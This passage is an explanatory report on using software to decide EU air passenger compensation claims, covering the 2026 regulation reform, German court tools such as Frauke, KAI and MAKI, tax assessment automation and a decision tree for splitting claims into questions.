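# Automated Decisions under Human Supervision in Mass Claims: Air Passenger Compensation and Similar Cases

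## Air passenger claims and the degrees of automation

Mass claims are large numbers of separate claims that raise the same few questions of fact and law. In the European Union the clearest example is compensation for delayed and cancelled flights. Two hundred passengers on the same late flight each acquire a right to the same fixed sum, and each claim may become a separate court file. Courts and public authorities have begun to use software on such files. Some software only sorts them, some drafts the decision, and in certain settings software decides before any person has read the case. A judge or official may supervise at any of these stages, and the value of that supervision depends a good deal on the stage at which it takes place.

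### The right to compensation

Regulation (EC) No 261/2004, the EU law behind these claims, covers all passengers departing from an airport in a member state, and passengers flying into the EU from elsewhere if an EU airline operates the flight. A passenger who arrives late in Paris from New York therefore has a claim against Air France but not against Delta, while both airlines owe the same compensation for a late flight from Paris to New York. The airline that operates the flight pays, whoever sold the ticket. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised air passenger rights* (2026) confirms that a reform agreed in June 2026 does not change this scope.

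The 2004 text gave fixed compensation for cancellations and denied boarding. In 2009, in the joined cases known as *Sturgeon*, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended this right to passengers who arrive three hours or more late. Passengers have no right to compensation for a cancellation if the airline gave at least two weeks' notice, or in some cases if it gave less notice but offered a close substitute.

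The sum depends on distance, not on the fare or the passenger's losses from the delay. It is 250 euros for journeys up to 1,500 kilometres, 400 euros for longer journeys within the EU and for other journeys between 1,500 and 3,500 kilometres, and 600 euros for the rest. The Commission's announcement simplifies this to 600 euros for every flight above 3,500 kilometres. The reform itself, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026), keeps the sum at 400 euros for all journeys within the EU over 1,500 kilometres. A calculation programmed from the announcement would therefore overpay each passenger from Helsinki to the Canary Islands by 200 euros.

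An airline does not have to pay compensation if it proves that extraordinary circumstances caused the particular disruption and that it could not have avoided the disruption even with all reasonable measures. An event is extraordinary only if it is not inherent in the airline's normal activity and is beyond its actual control. A thunderstorm may therefore excuse disruption to a flight due to land at noon but not to one due at eight in the evening, if the airline could have found another aircraft by then. Distance and delay are numbers, but deciding whether the airline took all reasonable measures requires a judgment on evidence, which can complicate an otherwise simple claim.

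### What changes in October 2027

Parliament approved the reform, now Regulation (EU) 2026/2202, on 7 July 2026 by 646 votes to 12, according to the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026). Μπαζαίος (2026), in *Πώς αλλάζουν τα αεροπορικά ταξίδια στην ΕΕ*, reports that it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, on 2 October 2026, entered into force on 22 October 2026 and applies from 23 October 2027. Brugarino (2026), in *Nuovi diritti per i passeggeri aerei, cosa cambia dal 2027*, gives the same dates for publication and application. The adopted text prescribes application twelve months after entry into force, which by a plain count would be 22 October 2027. Software that switches rules by date needs the exact day, so a court should take it from the Official Journal. Until the new regulation applies, the 2004 text and its case law govern.

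Most of the changes concern procedure. Within 96 hours of the end of the journey, the airline must tell the passenger electronically that compensation may be due and how to claim it. The passenger has nine months from the date of departure to submit a request. The 2004 text sets no deadline and leaves the matter to national limitation periods, which in Germany means three years counted from the end of the year. The airline has thirty days from receiving the request to pay or justify its refusal. A passenger who gets neither money nor a convincing answer can complain to the airline, which must normally send a reasoned reply within a month.

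A refusal that relies on extraordinary circumstances must be specific. The European Parliament and Council of the EU attached a list of events that count, including weather incompatible with safe flight, air traffic control restrictions, hidden manufacturing defects, damage from animals or foreign objects, and strikes at airports. Strikes by the airline's own staff count only if the strikers want something that only public authorities can grant. The airline must name the item it relies on and explain the causal link and the measures it took. Even for a listed event, it must prove causation and reasonable measures. The list is not exhaustive, so an airline can still plead other events, which someone must then test against the two general conditions.

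From late 2027, many files should contain an explanation tied to a numbered item. This should help system designers, because software can read and group such explanations far more easily than free-form letters. But a recital (one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) separates the explanation for the passenger from the proof that a court may demand. An airline that cites item 3(d) tells the passenger why it refuses to pay, but a court may still require it to prove that reason.

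*Sturgeon* gave the right to compensation to passengers who arrive three hours *or more* late, while the new text requires a delay *exceeding* three hours. A passenger who arrives exactly 180 minutes late therefore meets the *Sturgeon* threshold but not the new one. The reform also lets airlines halve the 600-euro sum when the passenger arrives no more than four hours late.

The legislators did not make compensation automatic. Once a passenger has chosen a refund, the airline must refund the ticket without a separate request, but the passenger must still ask for compensation for delay. The Commission has until October 2031 to report on whether further automation of requests or payments is feasible. If airlines one day pay compensation without a request, some disputes that now go to court would never begin. The first to disappear from the courts would be undisputed claims, which are the easiest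 to automate.

### How the claims reach the courts

In Germany these cases go to the *Amtsgerichte*, the local courts that hear smaller civil claims. The news agency dpa, in *Weniger Fluggastklagen gegen Airlines* (2026), cited a count by the Deutscher Richterbund, the German judges' association. The courts at the 20 largest airports received 53,150 passenger suits in the first half of 2026, down about 20 percent from 65,903 a year earlier. This was the first marked fall since 2021. In Cologne, suits rose by nearly 500 to 12,562. They fell 26 percent to 8,314 in Frankfurt and 25 percent to 8,133 in Königs Wusterhausen, a town whose court covers Berlin's airport. These three courts received more than half of the total.

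Nobody quoted in the report explains the fall, and it would be rash to attribute it to more punctual airlines or better software. Sven Rebehn, the association's managing director, said the intake was still double that of five years earlier and on course to pass 100,000 for the year. The association also complained that the courts still lacked a mature application to help them with these suits. The figures cover filings, which do not always lead to a contested judgment, because some airlines pay once the claim arrives and others never answer it.

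Few passengers would hire a lawyer over 250 euros, but a claims company will pursue the airline for them in return for a share of the money. The passenger enters a flight number on the company's web portal. The company then acts either under a mandate, in which case the passenger remains the claimant, or by assignment, in which case the passenger transfers the claim and the company sues in its own name. Either way, one company can bring thousands of cases against the same few airlines by using a template for the statement of claim and filling in the name, flight number, date and distance. Airlines' lawyers can use templates too. This lowers the parties' cost per case, but the court still needs a judge for every file.

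Airlines may have a financial reason to let claims go to court. A passenger commenting beneath the dpa report, who had sued three times that year, estimated that losing a suit over a 600-euro claim adds about 400 euros in costs. If that is right, an airline that pays 1,000 euros to each passenger who sues and nothing to the rest spends less than it would by paying every claim at once, provided more than four in ten passengers give up. One passenger's estimate is not evidence of what airlines intend, but the calculation is a reason not to treat the flood of claims as a problem of the courts alone. Faster judgments might weaken the incentive if they led fewer passengers to give up.

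### Judgments and administrative decisions

Canada sends comparable disputes to an administrative body, the Canadian Transportation Agency. Transport Canada's *Minister MacKinnon highlights plan to clear the backlog of air travel complaints* (2026) reports that the agency had a growing backlog of nearly 100,000 complaints on 1 May 2026. The German figure counts new cases over six months, while the Canadian one counts complaints waiting on a single day, so they are a poor basis for judging which country copes better.

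The Canadian case does indicate how much labour is involved. PAX News, a travel trade outlet, reported sworn evidence from a director at the federal transport department that each complaints officer handles one complaint a day on average. At that rate, a hundred officers working 220 days a year would need about four and a half years to handle 100,000 complaints, even if no new ones arrived.

The reported waiting time for a passenger's claim depends on when counting begins. The Canadian Transportation Agency's *Air travel complaints resolution process* sets a 90-day period for a decision, starting with the notice that opens the case, so the time a complaint spends in the queue before that notice does not count. CP24's *Air passenger backlog is real — but not ‘three years,’ expert argues* (2026) reports an average of 987 days as of September 2025. The legal technology company Courtready calculated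 that figure from the date of the flight and so included the time passengers took to complain, which is why the expert objects to it. An authority that wants to show that software has shortened its procedure should first define when the procedure begins.

Besides workload, courts and administrative bodies differ in who decides and how a decision can be challenged. In court, an independent judge gives a judgment after both sides have had the chance to put their case, and the judgment binds them. The loser can appeal to a higher court, but the law often restricts appeals over small sums. Once no appeal remains, the judgment is final. In an administrative body, an official applies a statute on behalf of an authority. Superiors can usually instruct that official, the authority can often correct its own mistake, and a person who disagrees can go to court. Some courts have full jurisdiction, which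 means they can examine all questions of fact and law and replace the decision, while others check only whether the authority acted lawfully.

A court can review an authority's automated decisions, but only a higher court can review a court's automated judgments, and for a 250-euro claim perhaps no one can. This is a reason to set stricter requirements for automation in courts. It is a weaker reason to relax the requirements for authorities than lawyers tend to assume, because a right to sue protects only people who use it, and most people will not sue over a few hundred euros unless a company does it for them.

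EU air passengers can take their claims to an out-of-court body or to a court. The 2026 reform lets them use an out-of-court body after they have complained to the airline, and a recital adds that this option must neither prevent nor hinder access to the courts.

### Five degrees of automation

Suppose a passenger's flight from Cologne to Palma de Mallorca lands three hours and forty minutes late, and she claims 250 euros in compensation. The airline replies that air traffic control had restricted departures. Software can be involved in this case to five different degrees.

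| Degree | What the software does | What the judge or official does |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and sorting | Works out the distance, the delay and the sum, and groups the file with others from the same flight | Reads the file, decides and writes the decision |
| Drafting from text modules | Fills standard paragraphs with the names, times and sums | Decides first, then chooses the paragraphs |
| Proposed decision | Prepares a result, with or without reasons | Must adopt, change or reject the result before it takes effect |
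| Automated decision with human review on request | Issues the decision to the parties | Considers the case only if a party asks |
| Automated decision without human review | Issues the decision to the parties | Sets up and monitors the system, but does not consider the individual case |

Drafting and proposing can look identical on the screen, since both end in a finished text, but in drafting the judge reaches the result before the system does, and in proposing the system reaches it first. A judge who has rejected the air traffic control defence and then clicks on the paragraph for that outcome is using the system as a typing aid. If the defence is already rejected when the judge opens the file, the judge has to start from that result and look for reasons to disagree. The judge is then a reviewer, meaning a judge or official who must consider a proposed decision before it takes effect.

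A proposed decision differs from an automated one in what happens when nobody acts. If nobody reads the proposal, it has no effect and the Palma claim waits. An automated decision with review on request stands unless the passenger objects. The passenger has to notice the mistake, understand it and object, possibly within a deadline, so the people least able to do this carry most of the risk.

That line is clear in a statute but less clear in practice. A reviewer who must finish sixty proposed decisions in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including time to read the airline's exhibits. If the reviewer adopts them without independently examining the case, which is rubber-stamping, the procedure has become automated even though a person signs the decision. Meaningful supervision requires someone who has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result, and who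 does change it when it is wrong. Establishing whether a system has that kind of supervision requires examining working conditions and records, since it cannot be determined from the software's label.

Sorting can also disadvantage passengers, even though the software decides nothing. If the program puts the Palma claim in a pile marked "extraordinary circumstances likely", and the court deals with that pile last or gives it to a judge who expects weak cases, the passenger may wait longer or face a more sceptical judge. A court that wants to stay at the lowest degree of automation has to monitor what its staff do with the piles.

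### Two kinds of software

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written and gives the same output for the same input. For the Palma claim, the rule might be that if the departure airport is in the EU, the delay exceeds 180 minutes and the distance is 1,500 kilometres or less, the sum is 250 euros. A lawyer can read each step and find the one that went wrong. The weakness is that the program applies a mistaken condition to every claim. If the programmer writes "exceeds" where the threshold in the law in force is still "three hours or more", every passenger who arrived exactly three hours late loses. Such a system also cannot use a letter from the airline until someone has turned it into data, and no list of conditions will cover everything that "all reasonable measures" might mean on a given day.

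A language model can deal with the letter. Training on very large amounts of text enables it to extract facts from documents, summarise arguments and draft reasons in passable legal prose, and nobody has to foresee how an airline will phrase its defence. But it can also state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. It may give the arrival time of the wrong flight, or report that the airline submitted an air traffic control log when the file contains only a sentence alleging that one exists. Depending on its settings, it may also answer the same question differently on two occasions. Its mistakes may not follow a pattern that anyone could identify from a list of conditions.

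A designer can combine a language model with a rule-based system. The language model reads the pleadings and fills in a form, the rule-based system calculates the sum from the form, and the language model drafts the reasons. The rule-based system is better at arithmetic, but its result depends on the data the model extracts. If the model mistakes the scheduled arrival time for the actual one, the rule-based system will correctly calculate a delay of zero minutes from that data, and the draft will clearly explain why the passenger gets nothing. A reviewer can find the mistake by checking the times against the airline's flight record, but not by reading the draft alone.

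## Systems that courts and authorities use now

In June 2021 the conference of German state justice ministers (Justizministerkonferenz) discussed the airport courts' caseload. It noted in *Effizientere Bearbeitung von Fluggastrechteklagen bei Gericht durch den Einsatz von digitalen Systemen* (2021) that passengers and airlines were both already using specialised software, while the number of suits remained high. German courts have since tried out several programs of their own.

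The best guide to the status of these programs is an April 2026 paper on AI in the courts by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). Its annexes list dozens of projects with their developers and stages, and group four of them under mass proceedings. Only one of the four, OLGA, is in regular use. It helps the higher regional courts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe with lawsuits over diesel cars, not flights.

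### Tools for German judges

Five programs on the presidents' list bear directly on air passenger claims.

| Program | What goes in | What comes out | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauke, Frankfurt local court | The parties' pleadings | Suggested text modules for the judgment | Finished project, never more than a demonstrator |
| XJustiz-Generator, Cologne local court | Pleadings as PDF files | Names, addresses and similar data for the court's case management system | Regular use |
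| KAI, Königs Wusterhausen local court | Anonymised earlier rulings | A searchable collection and a comparison of arguments | Available to judges |
| MAKI, six states | The electronic case file | Data, summaries, text modules and draft text | Testing and development |
| Fluggastrechteverfahren II, Erding local court | The statement of claim | A draft judgment | Pilot for selected types of case |

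Frauke, short for the German for "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator", is the best known of these systems. The Frankfurt court built it with IBM. According to press reports summarised in *Überlastung des Amtsgerichts Köln* (Pfeil, 2024), a question to the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, the program analyses the pleadings, picks out data such as the flight details, and suggests text modules for the judgment. In the Palma case from the previous section, it might detect that the airline blames air traffic control and offer the paragraphs that Frankfurt judges use for that defence. The judge would still have to decide whether the airline had proved it.

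This puts Frauke at the second degree of automation, but only if the judge chooses the outcome first. A designer can ensure this by making the program show no text until the judge has entered an outcome.

Frauke was a demonstrator from 2022, a working model built to show what was possible. Articles about AI in the courts still present it as a tool in use, which is outdated. According to Pfeil, Brandenburg wanted to join the Frankfurt project and had agreed this with Hesse. Brandenburg later commissioned KAI, and Hesse joined MAKI.

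KAI ("Königs Wusterhausen Artificial Intelligence") works on old rulings, unlike Frauke, which worked on the pleadings in the current case. According to Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *KI entlastet die Brandenburger Justiz* (2024), the court first had to anonymise and export thousands of its own judgments and orders, along with those of the appeal court. The software extracts the legal arguments from these rulings and sets them side by side. A judge with the Palma file could look up how the court has dealt with air traffic control restrictions before and which evidence it found sufficient. KAI belongs at the lowest degree because the judge then reads the file, decides and writes the judgment without its help.

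By December 2024 the project had cost about 140,000 euros, a little over 17 euros for each air passenger suit that reached Königs Wusterhausen in the first half of 2026. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to such tools. Maintaining the collection of rulings may be harder. Once the reformed regulation applies, some old rulings will no longer apply to new flights, but the court will still need them for older ones, so KAI will have to show which law each ruling applied.

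MAKI is the most ambitious of the five. The name stands for assistance with mass proceedings by means of AI. Lower Saxony leads the project, the federal government pays for it, and the software company SINC builds it. In June 2025 Lower Saxony was developing it with Brandenburg, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia. Baden-Württemberg and Hamburg have since joined.

Ministerium der Justiz und für Digitalisierung des Landes Brandenburg's *KI-Projekt MAKI* (2025) describes one component that extracts data from the file, another that manages text modules, and a language model that generates text. Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz und für den Rechtsstaat's *Neues aus dem Forum KI* (2025) adds that MAKI connects several language models to a web-based view of the electronic file. A judge could therefore open the Palma case, have the program summarise and compare both sides' arguments, and then ask for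 a draft.

Judges can write and adapt their own text modules in MAKI, and the program is supposed to learn how each judge works, recognise comparable cases and draw on earlier decisions. This respects judges' independence better than a central template would. But if one judge usually accepts the air traffic control defence and a colleague usually rejects it, MAKI may suggest opposite results for two passengers on the same flight. Each draft will look familiar to the judge who reads it, so neither judge may notice the conflict. A court could detect such conflicts by comparing outcomes by flight number.

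MAKI's functions fall at different degrees on the scale. Summaries and comparisons belong at the lowest degree and text modules at the second. A generated draft that contains a result belongs at the third, because it is a proposed decision. The court presidents mention only that MAKI structures, summarises and compares files, and they want language models to do only preparatory work, so it is unclear how much drafting MAKI will do in regular use.

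The system has been slow to reach the courts that need it. Brandenburg expected the first pilots to be at local courts near large airports, but the test sites named in April 2026 were the regional courts of Hildesheim and Osnabrück, one level above the local courts where passengers sue. Hesse intended to prepare a pilot focused on air passenger claims during 2025, but more than a year later its tests were still being planned. Baden-Württemberg also planned to take part in a test on such claims. In September 2026, the German judges' association was still calling for more use of AI in these cases, according to Gaugele's *Verspätete Flüge*.

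The pilot in Erding, the court for Munich airport, attracts less attention than MAKI but goes straight to the third degree. The software extracts data from the statement of claim and produces a draft judgment for certain types of case. The courts in Nuremberg and Memmingen may adopt it later. The statement of claim contains only the passenger's side, which is enough for a draft if the airline never answers, as sometimes happens. If the airline does answer, the judge has to work its defence into a text that the program wrote without it. The presidents themselves urge caution with pre-formulated decisions because a draft can steer the judge's thinking even when the judge formally decides.

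Of the systems described here, the XJustiz-Generator in Cologne does the least. It is in regular use at the court with the most passenger suits in Germany. It searches a PDF for signs that the case concerns a flight. If it finds them, it copies the parties' names, addresses and similar data into a format that the court's case management system can read, so that clerks no longer have to type them in. The search does not use AI. A wrong address can delay a case, but it gives no indication of who should win.

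### What the courts have measured

The presidents' entries for these five programs contain no figures on time saved, errors or how often judges change the output. Brandenburg's justice ministry reported that the first tests of KAI had shown potential to make the courts' work significantly easier, but gave no numbers.

Another Hessian project shows the risk of relying on such reports. In February 2025, the regional courts in Frankfurt and Darmstadt were testing Codefy, a program that searches and structures case files, and the state's justice ministry described the preliminary feedback as very positive. By April 2026, the pilot had ended and Hesse had no current plans to use the program regularly. The entry doesn't give the reason, which may have been cost or a competing product.

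Hesse did better at evaluating Emma, a project in which software robots took over repetitive clicks in the court office. The state assessed the efficiency gain, found it marginal and decided against a wider rollout. Such a negative result saves money, and other states can learn from it. No comparable evaluation exists for Frauke, although four years have passed since the demonstrator.

### The German online procedure

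The programs above fit into ordinary court proceedings. Since 15 April 2026, Germany has also been testing a separate procedure designed to be digital from filing to judgment. BMJV's *Zivilgerichtliches Online-Verfahren* (2026), a set of answers from the federal justice ministry, describes the procedure, which would work as follows for the passenger to Palma.

1. She answers questions on the ministry's website. The service for air passengers first checks whether she may have a claim. It then helps her find the right court and turns her answers into a statement of claim.
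2. She files the claim through an electronic mailbox, for which she needs an identity card with the online function activated and a federal user account. If she has a lawyer, the lawyer downloads the claim as a PDF and files it through the mailbox for lawyers.
3. She pays the court fee in advance. For the smallest claims this is 80 euros instead of the usual 120.
4. The court serves the claim on the airline by post and explains how to reply digitally.
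5. The parties set out their arguments in writing. The judge can usually do without an oral hearing or hold one by video.
6. The judge decides the case and sends out the judgment electronically, without a separate session to pronounce it.

After the claimant submits the claim, the judge reads the file, assesses the air traffic control defence and writes the decision. No software evaluates the claim at this stage, so the online procedure has the lowest degree of automation.

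The preliminary check is the part of the service that most needs monitoring. It has existed since March 2025, when the ministry opened an earlier version of the service for seven courts (dpa-AFX, *Neues Onlineportal für Klagen von Fluggästen*, 2025). Claims from that version went into ordinary proceedings. The check uses standard questions, and its result is not binding. But if the result wrongly indicates that a passenger probably has no claim, she may give up, and no judge will see the mistake. The ministry could measure this risk by having lawyers review a random sample of negative results.

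The service currently sends the claim to the court as a PDF. This uniform document is easier to read than a free-form letter, but software cannot process its contents directly. Although the passenger typed her flight number into a field, someone at the court has to extract it from the text, by hand or with a program like the one in Cologne. The ministry plans to send a structured data set along with the PDF in future.

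Eighteen local courts in ten German states are taking part in the trial of an online civil procedure. Most accept money claims of up to 10,000 euros, for example from tenancies or road accidents. Five accept only air passenger claims: Erding, Eilenburg, Düsseldorf, Steinfurt and Königs Wusterhausen. Each state names its own courts by ordinance. Land Hessen (2026) brought in Frankfurt on the first day, 15 April, while Ministerium der Justiz und für Digitalisierung des Landes Brandenburg (2026) set 1 October 2026 for Königs Wusterhausen. Other courts joined on 20 April or 1 June. The sources disagree on when Mannheim started. Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer's *Gesetz zur Entwicklung und Erprobung eines Online-Verfahrens in der Zivilgerichtsbarkeit* (2026) gives 15 April, and the ministry gives 20 April.

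The courts taking part in the trial receive a large part of the caseload. *Zahl der Fluggastklagen sinkt erstmals seit fünf Jahren* (2026), an article on the aviation news site airliners.de, breaks down the suits filed in the first half of 2026 by court. The participating courts in Frankfurt, Königs Wusterhausen, Düsseldorf, Hamburg and Erding together received 29,724 suits, about 56 percent of the total at the 20 largest airports. Cologne, the busiest court, is not taking part.

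In practice the share will be much smaller, because only private individuals can sue in the online procedure. A claims company that sues in its own name has to use ordinary proceedings. Lawyers can use the procedure for individual clients, but the ministry has yet to build an input system for them, and a law firm with a thousand similar cases is unlikely to want to answer the same questions separately for each one. Sächsisches Staatsministerium der Justiz's *Sächsische Amtsgerichte erproben Online-Klageverfahren* (2026) also describes the procedure as mainly for individual claims, and Saxony therefore expects no wave of lawsuits. The procedure may well help passengers who would otherwise not sue, but it is doubtful that it can relieve the courts of mass claims as long as it excludes many of the claimants who bring them.

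The ministry describes the current version as a minimal product that it will extend in response to feedback. It will evaluate the trial after two, four and eight years, so the first official results should come in 2028. In its press release, the ministry calls the trial a real-world laboratory (BMJV, 2026). A test of this kind needs a comparison, and the ministry can easily use ordinary proceedings, in which the same judges will be deciding very similar claims at the same time.

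### Tax assessments without an official

German tax offices have automated much more of their decision-making than the courts have. When a taxpayer files an income tax return electronically, the software compares it with the figures that employers, pension funds and health insurers have already reported, which cover much of the relevant data, and calculates the tax. A risk filter then checks for anything unusual, such as a large deduction that did not appear the year before. Flagged returns go to an official, and for the rest the software issues the assessment without any official having read the return.

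The German Fiscal Code, which has allowed automated tax assessments since 2017, also provides other ways for a file to reach an official. The system must select a sufficient number of returns at random, and officials can select files themselves. Taxpayers can have an official review their return by writing in its free-text field, which is for information that does not fit the form. Courts could add a similar field to their forms, because it lets the person who knows that a case is unusual remove it from automated processing before the decision.

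Returns that pass the filter receive an automated decision with human review on request, the fourth of the five degrees. If the taxpayer objects within one month, an official has to consider the case. For returns that the filter stops, the software only calculates and sorts, so the same system works at two different degrees.

The Fiscal Code requires the tax authorities to check regularly whether their filters work. It also forbids them to publish details that might help people evade tax, so outsiders cannot tell how many wrong assessments get through. A filter that looks for lost revenue will more easily find a taxpayer who claims too much than one who has forgotten a deduction.

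Much of this does not apply to air passenger claims. The tax office can check a salary against the employer's report, and the employer usually has no reason to misreport it. In the Palma case, the airline has the most detailed records of the delay and its causes, and it will have to pay if the passenger wins. A court also has to protect both parties against errors, so it could not use a filter designed to protect only one.

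The Canadian Transportation Agency has a strong reason to automate because of its long backlog, but it seems to have automated little beyond its online complaint form. Under its published procedure, an officer first tries to mediate between the passenger and the airline, and decides the case if mediation fails. Each officer's low daily output also suggests that the work is done largely by hand. The agency reaches at most the lowest degree on the scale used here.

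### An AI arbitrator and a robot judge that never existed

The American Arbitration Association, a private non-profit organisation that administers disputes outside the courts, announced an AI arbitrator in September 2025 and launched it that November. The service was initially open to two-party construction disputes in which both sides agreed to use it and wanted a decision based on documents alone. The association developed the system from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, and experienced arbitrators refined it.

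The parties upload their submissions and evidence. The software summarises the claims, and the parties can check the summary for errors. The software then assesses the merits and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

Despite its name, the AI arbitrator only proposes a decision, which is the same degree of automation as in the Erding pilot. The Erding software fills in a judgment for selected types of case from data in the claim, while the AI arbitrator weighs both sides' evidence and argues for a result, so the human arbitrator has more to check. At the launch, the association advertised savings in time and money but gave no figure for how often arbitrators had changed the substance of the drafts, which would be a better indication of the quality of the supervision.

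Courts could usefully copy the practice of showing the parties the software's summary before it drafts anything. The Palma passenger could then point out that the software has confused the scheduled arrival with the actual one. She knows when she landed and has good reason to read the summary carefully, while a reviewer with sixty files to finish that day may miss the mistake. The consent of both parties is harder to copy, because an airline does not choose to be sued and a court has to decide the claim even if the airline dislikes the method.

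Estonia's "robot judge", the most famous example of an automated judge, does not exist. In March 2019 the American magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry wanted one for small claims of less than 7,000 euros. The parties would upload their documents, the software would decide, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. Newspapers and law journals around the world repeated the story, often as if the system were already running.

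The ministry corrected the story in February 2022 in a statement titled *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. It said that Estonia had no such project and had never had the ambition to start one, either for small claims or for court proceedings in general. The ministry was looking for ways to reduce the workload of judges and court staff by automating individual procedural steps. The system in the story would have ranked at the fourth degree, the same as German tax assessment and higher than every court program described here.

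## Dividing a claim into questions that software can and cannot decide

A court that wants to use software on air passenger claims first has to break each claim into questions, because software can answer some of them reliably and others hardly at all. Suppose a passenger flies 1,900 kilometres from Cologne to Greece and arrives 3 hours and 40 minutes late. She sues for 400 euros, more than the 250 euros in the earlier Palma example because her flight was longer. The airline replies in one sentence that an air traffic control restriction caused the delay.

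### The decision tree

The questions form a tree, in which each answer determines what the court asks next. The questions are of four types. In a lookup, software takes a fact from a table, such as the country in which an airport lies. In a calculation, it applies a formula to numbers. An extraction finds a fact in a document, such as the arrival time in the airline's letter. An evaluation requires someone to weigh evidence against a standard such as "all reasonable measures".

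| Question | Evidence | Who must prove it | Kind of answer | Greek case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the court have jurisdiction? | Airports, sum claimed | Claimant | Lookup | Yes, departure from Cologne |
| Does the right belong to the claimant? | Passenger's name, any assignment | Claimant | Extraction | Yes, she sues for herself |
| Did the passenger have a confirmed booking? | Booking confirmation | Claimant | Extraction | Yes |
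| Does EU law cover the flight? | Airports, operating airline | Claimant | Lookup | Yes |
| How long was the journey? | Airport coordinates | Claimant | Calculation | 1,900 km |
| How late did the passenger arrive? | Scheduled and actual arrival times | Claimant | Extraction, then calculation | 220 minutes |
| If the airline cancelled, when did it give notice? | The notice, any substitute flight | Airline | Extraction, then calculation | No cancellation |
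| Did extraordinary circumstances cause the delay? | Air traffic control messages, weather data | Airline | Evaluation | Open |
| Did the airline take all reasonable measures? | Records of aircraft, crews and alternatives | Airline | Evaluation | Open |
| How much does the airline owe? | The answers above | – | Calculation | 400 euros or nothing |

The programmer needs the column on proof because it shows who loses a point when the file contains no evidence on it. The airline loses if nobody can show when it announced a cancellation, and the passenger loses if nobody can show that they had a booking. A program that treats every empty field as a "no" will therefore get some of these questions wrong, and will repeat the error in every file with the same gap.

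Software can get some of the easy questions wrong. The flight number on a ticket may belong to a partner airline instead of the one that operated the flight. Passengers can sue at the place of departure or arrival, and the Court of Justice clarified in *Deutsche Lufthansa v AirHelp* (C-551/24) that assigning the claim to a company does not change this. Since 2014 the Court has treated a flight as arriving when the first door opens, but public tracking data usually record the landing, which is several minutes earlier. Those minutes could decide a case where the data show a delay of 177 minutes, just under the three-hour threshold, but not one where they show 220.

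The 400 euros in the Greek case follow from fixed rules. EU law covers the flight because it left from an EU airport. Its distance of 1,900 kilometres puts it in the 400-euro band, and its delay of 220 minutes is 40 minutes over the three-hour minimum. A short rule-based program can work this out, and a clerk can check it in a minute or two. But the airline owes this sum only if its defence fails.

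### The 2026 ruling on air traffic control

For most of 2026, it seemed that software might be able to decide that defence too. On 21 January the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, ruled on a question from a Warsaw court (T-134/25). It held that an air traffic management decision is not part of an airline's normal activity. It also held that such a decision is beyond the airline's control, whatever the reason for it, provided the airline did not contribute to it. The decision could therefore count as an extraordinary circumstance. A program applying this rule would have needed little more than a message from air traffic control and some assurance that the airline had not contributed to the decision.

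On 8 October 2026 the Court of Justice set that ruling aside in case C-108/26 RX. *Corte di giustizia dell'Unione Europea Seconda Sezione Sentenza 8 ottobre 2026* (2026), EIUS's Italian text of the judgment, gives the facts. A passenger flew from Izmir in Turkey to Warsaw on 25 July 2023, on an aircraft that had first flown from Katowice in Poland to Izmir.

| Event | Scheduled (UTC) | Actual (UTC) | Minutes late |
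|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off in Katowice | 14:55 | 16:02 | 67 |
| Landing in Izmir | 17:20 | 18:32 | 72 |
| Take-off in Izmir | 18:20 | 21:40 | 200 |
| Landing in Warsaw | 21:10 | 00:17 | 187 |

Bad weather had led to airspace restrictions over Hungary and Romania, and at 12:55 air traffic control assigned the first flight a later departure slot. After the aircraft landed in Izmir, the airline found a technical fault that took 128 minutes to repair. The 72-minute delay from the first flight and the 128-minute repair add up to the 200-minute delay at take-off. The aircraft made up 13 minutes on the way to Warsaw.

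The passenger assigned her claim to a collection company, which demanded 400 euros. If the 72 minutes count as extraordinary and the court deducts them, 115 minutes remain and the airline owes nothing. If they do not count, the delay is 187 minutes and the airline owes the full sum, unless it has another defence. The arithmetic is simple, and the 400 euros depend on how a judge classifies the restriction.

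The Court of Justice held that an air traffic management decision is not in itself an extraordinary circumstance. According to El Derecho's *Problemas en el tráfico aéreo no bastan para denegar una indemnización* (2026), it regarded such decisions as ordinary and regular events for airlines. The national court must examine the event behind each decision, and the airline must prove that this event was beyond its control. An event can qualify if it is serious enough to prevent the airline from operating the flight safely and on schedule. If another cause, such as a technical fault, contributed to the delay, the court deducts only the part of the delay caused by the extraordinary event.

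The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had given an example of this in his opinion of 10 September. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rzecznik generalny TSUE* (2026), he wanted national courts to establish whether a restriction was caused by extreme weather or merely by ordinary operational limits or congestion. The Court agreed with him fully, according to the same newspaper's *Wyrok TSUE korzystny dla pasażerów. Chodzi o odszkodowania za opóźniony lot* (2026).

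This could affect many files. Katarzyna Tobiasz, a lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita that airlines had very often rejected claims by treating an air traffic control decision as an automatic excuse. In *Unik dom sätter fokus på flygresenärers rättigheter* (Eriksson, 2026), the Swedish passenger rights lawyer Michael Forvass calls this excuse a "free pass". Neither lawyer gives figures, but a court could count such defences in its own files.

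The wording of the law also makes this question difficult for a language model. Under recital 15 of the 2004 regulation, the effect of an air traffic management decision on a particular aircraft on a particular day should count as extraordinary if it causes a long delay despite all reasonable measures. A model that drafts from the regulation alone could quote this sentence accurately and still reach a result that the Court has rejected. Air traffic control restrictions also appear in the list that applies from October 2027, so courts will have to decide how much of the ruling still applies to later flights. The tree therefore needs a branch for the flight date.

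### Taking the defence apart

After the ruling, the airline's sentence in the Greek case raises at least five questions, some of which software can still help to answer.

1. Did air traffic control restrict this aircraft? The slot message sent to the airline shows this, so software can extract the answer.
2. What event led to the restriction? Slot messages normally carry a code for the cause, and software can read whether it stands for weather or a lack of capacity.
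3. Was the event extraordinary? The code "weather" covers both a violent storm and a line of showers that reduced the number of aircraft per hour. A judge has to evaluate how serious it was.
4. How many of the 220 minutes did it cause? This is a calculation if the airline's records assign every minute to a cause, and otherwise an evaluation.
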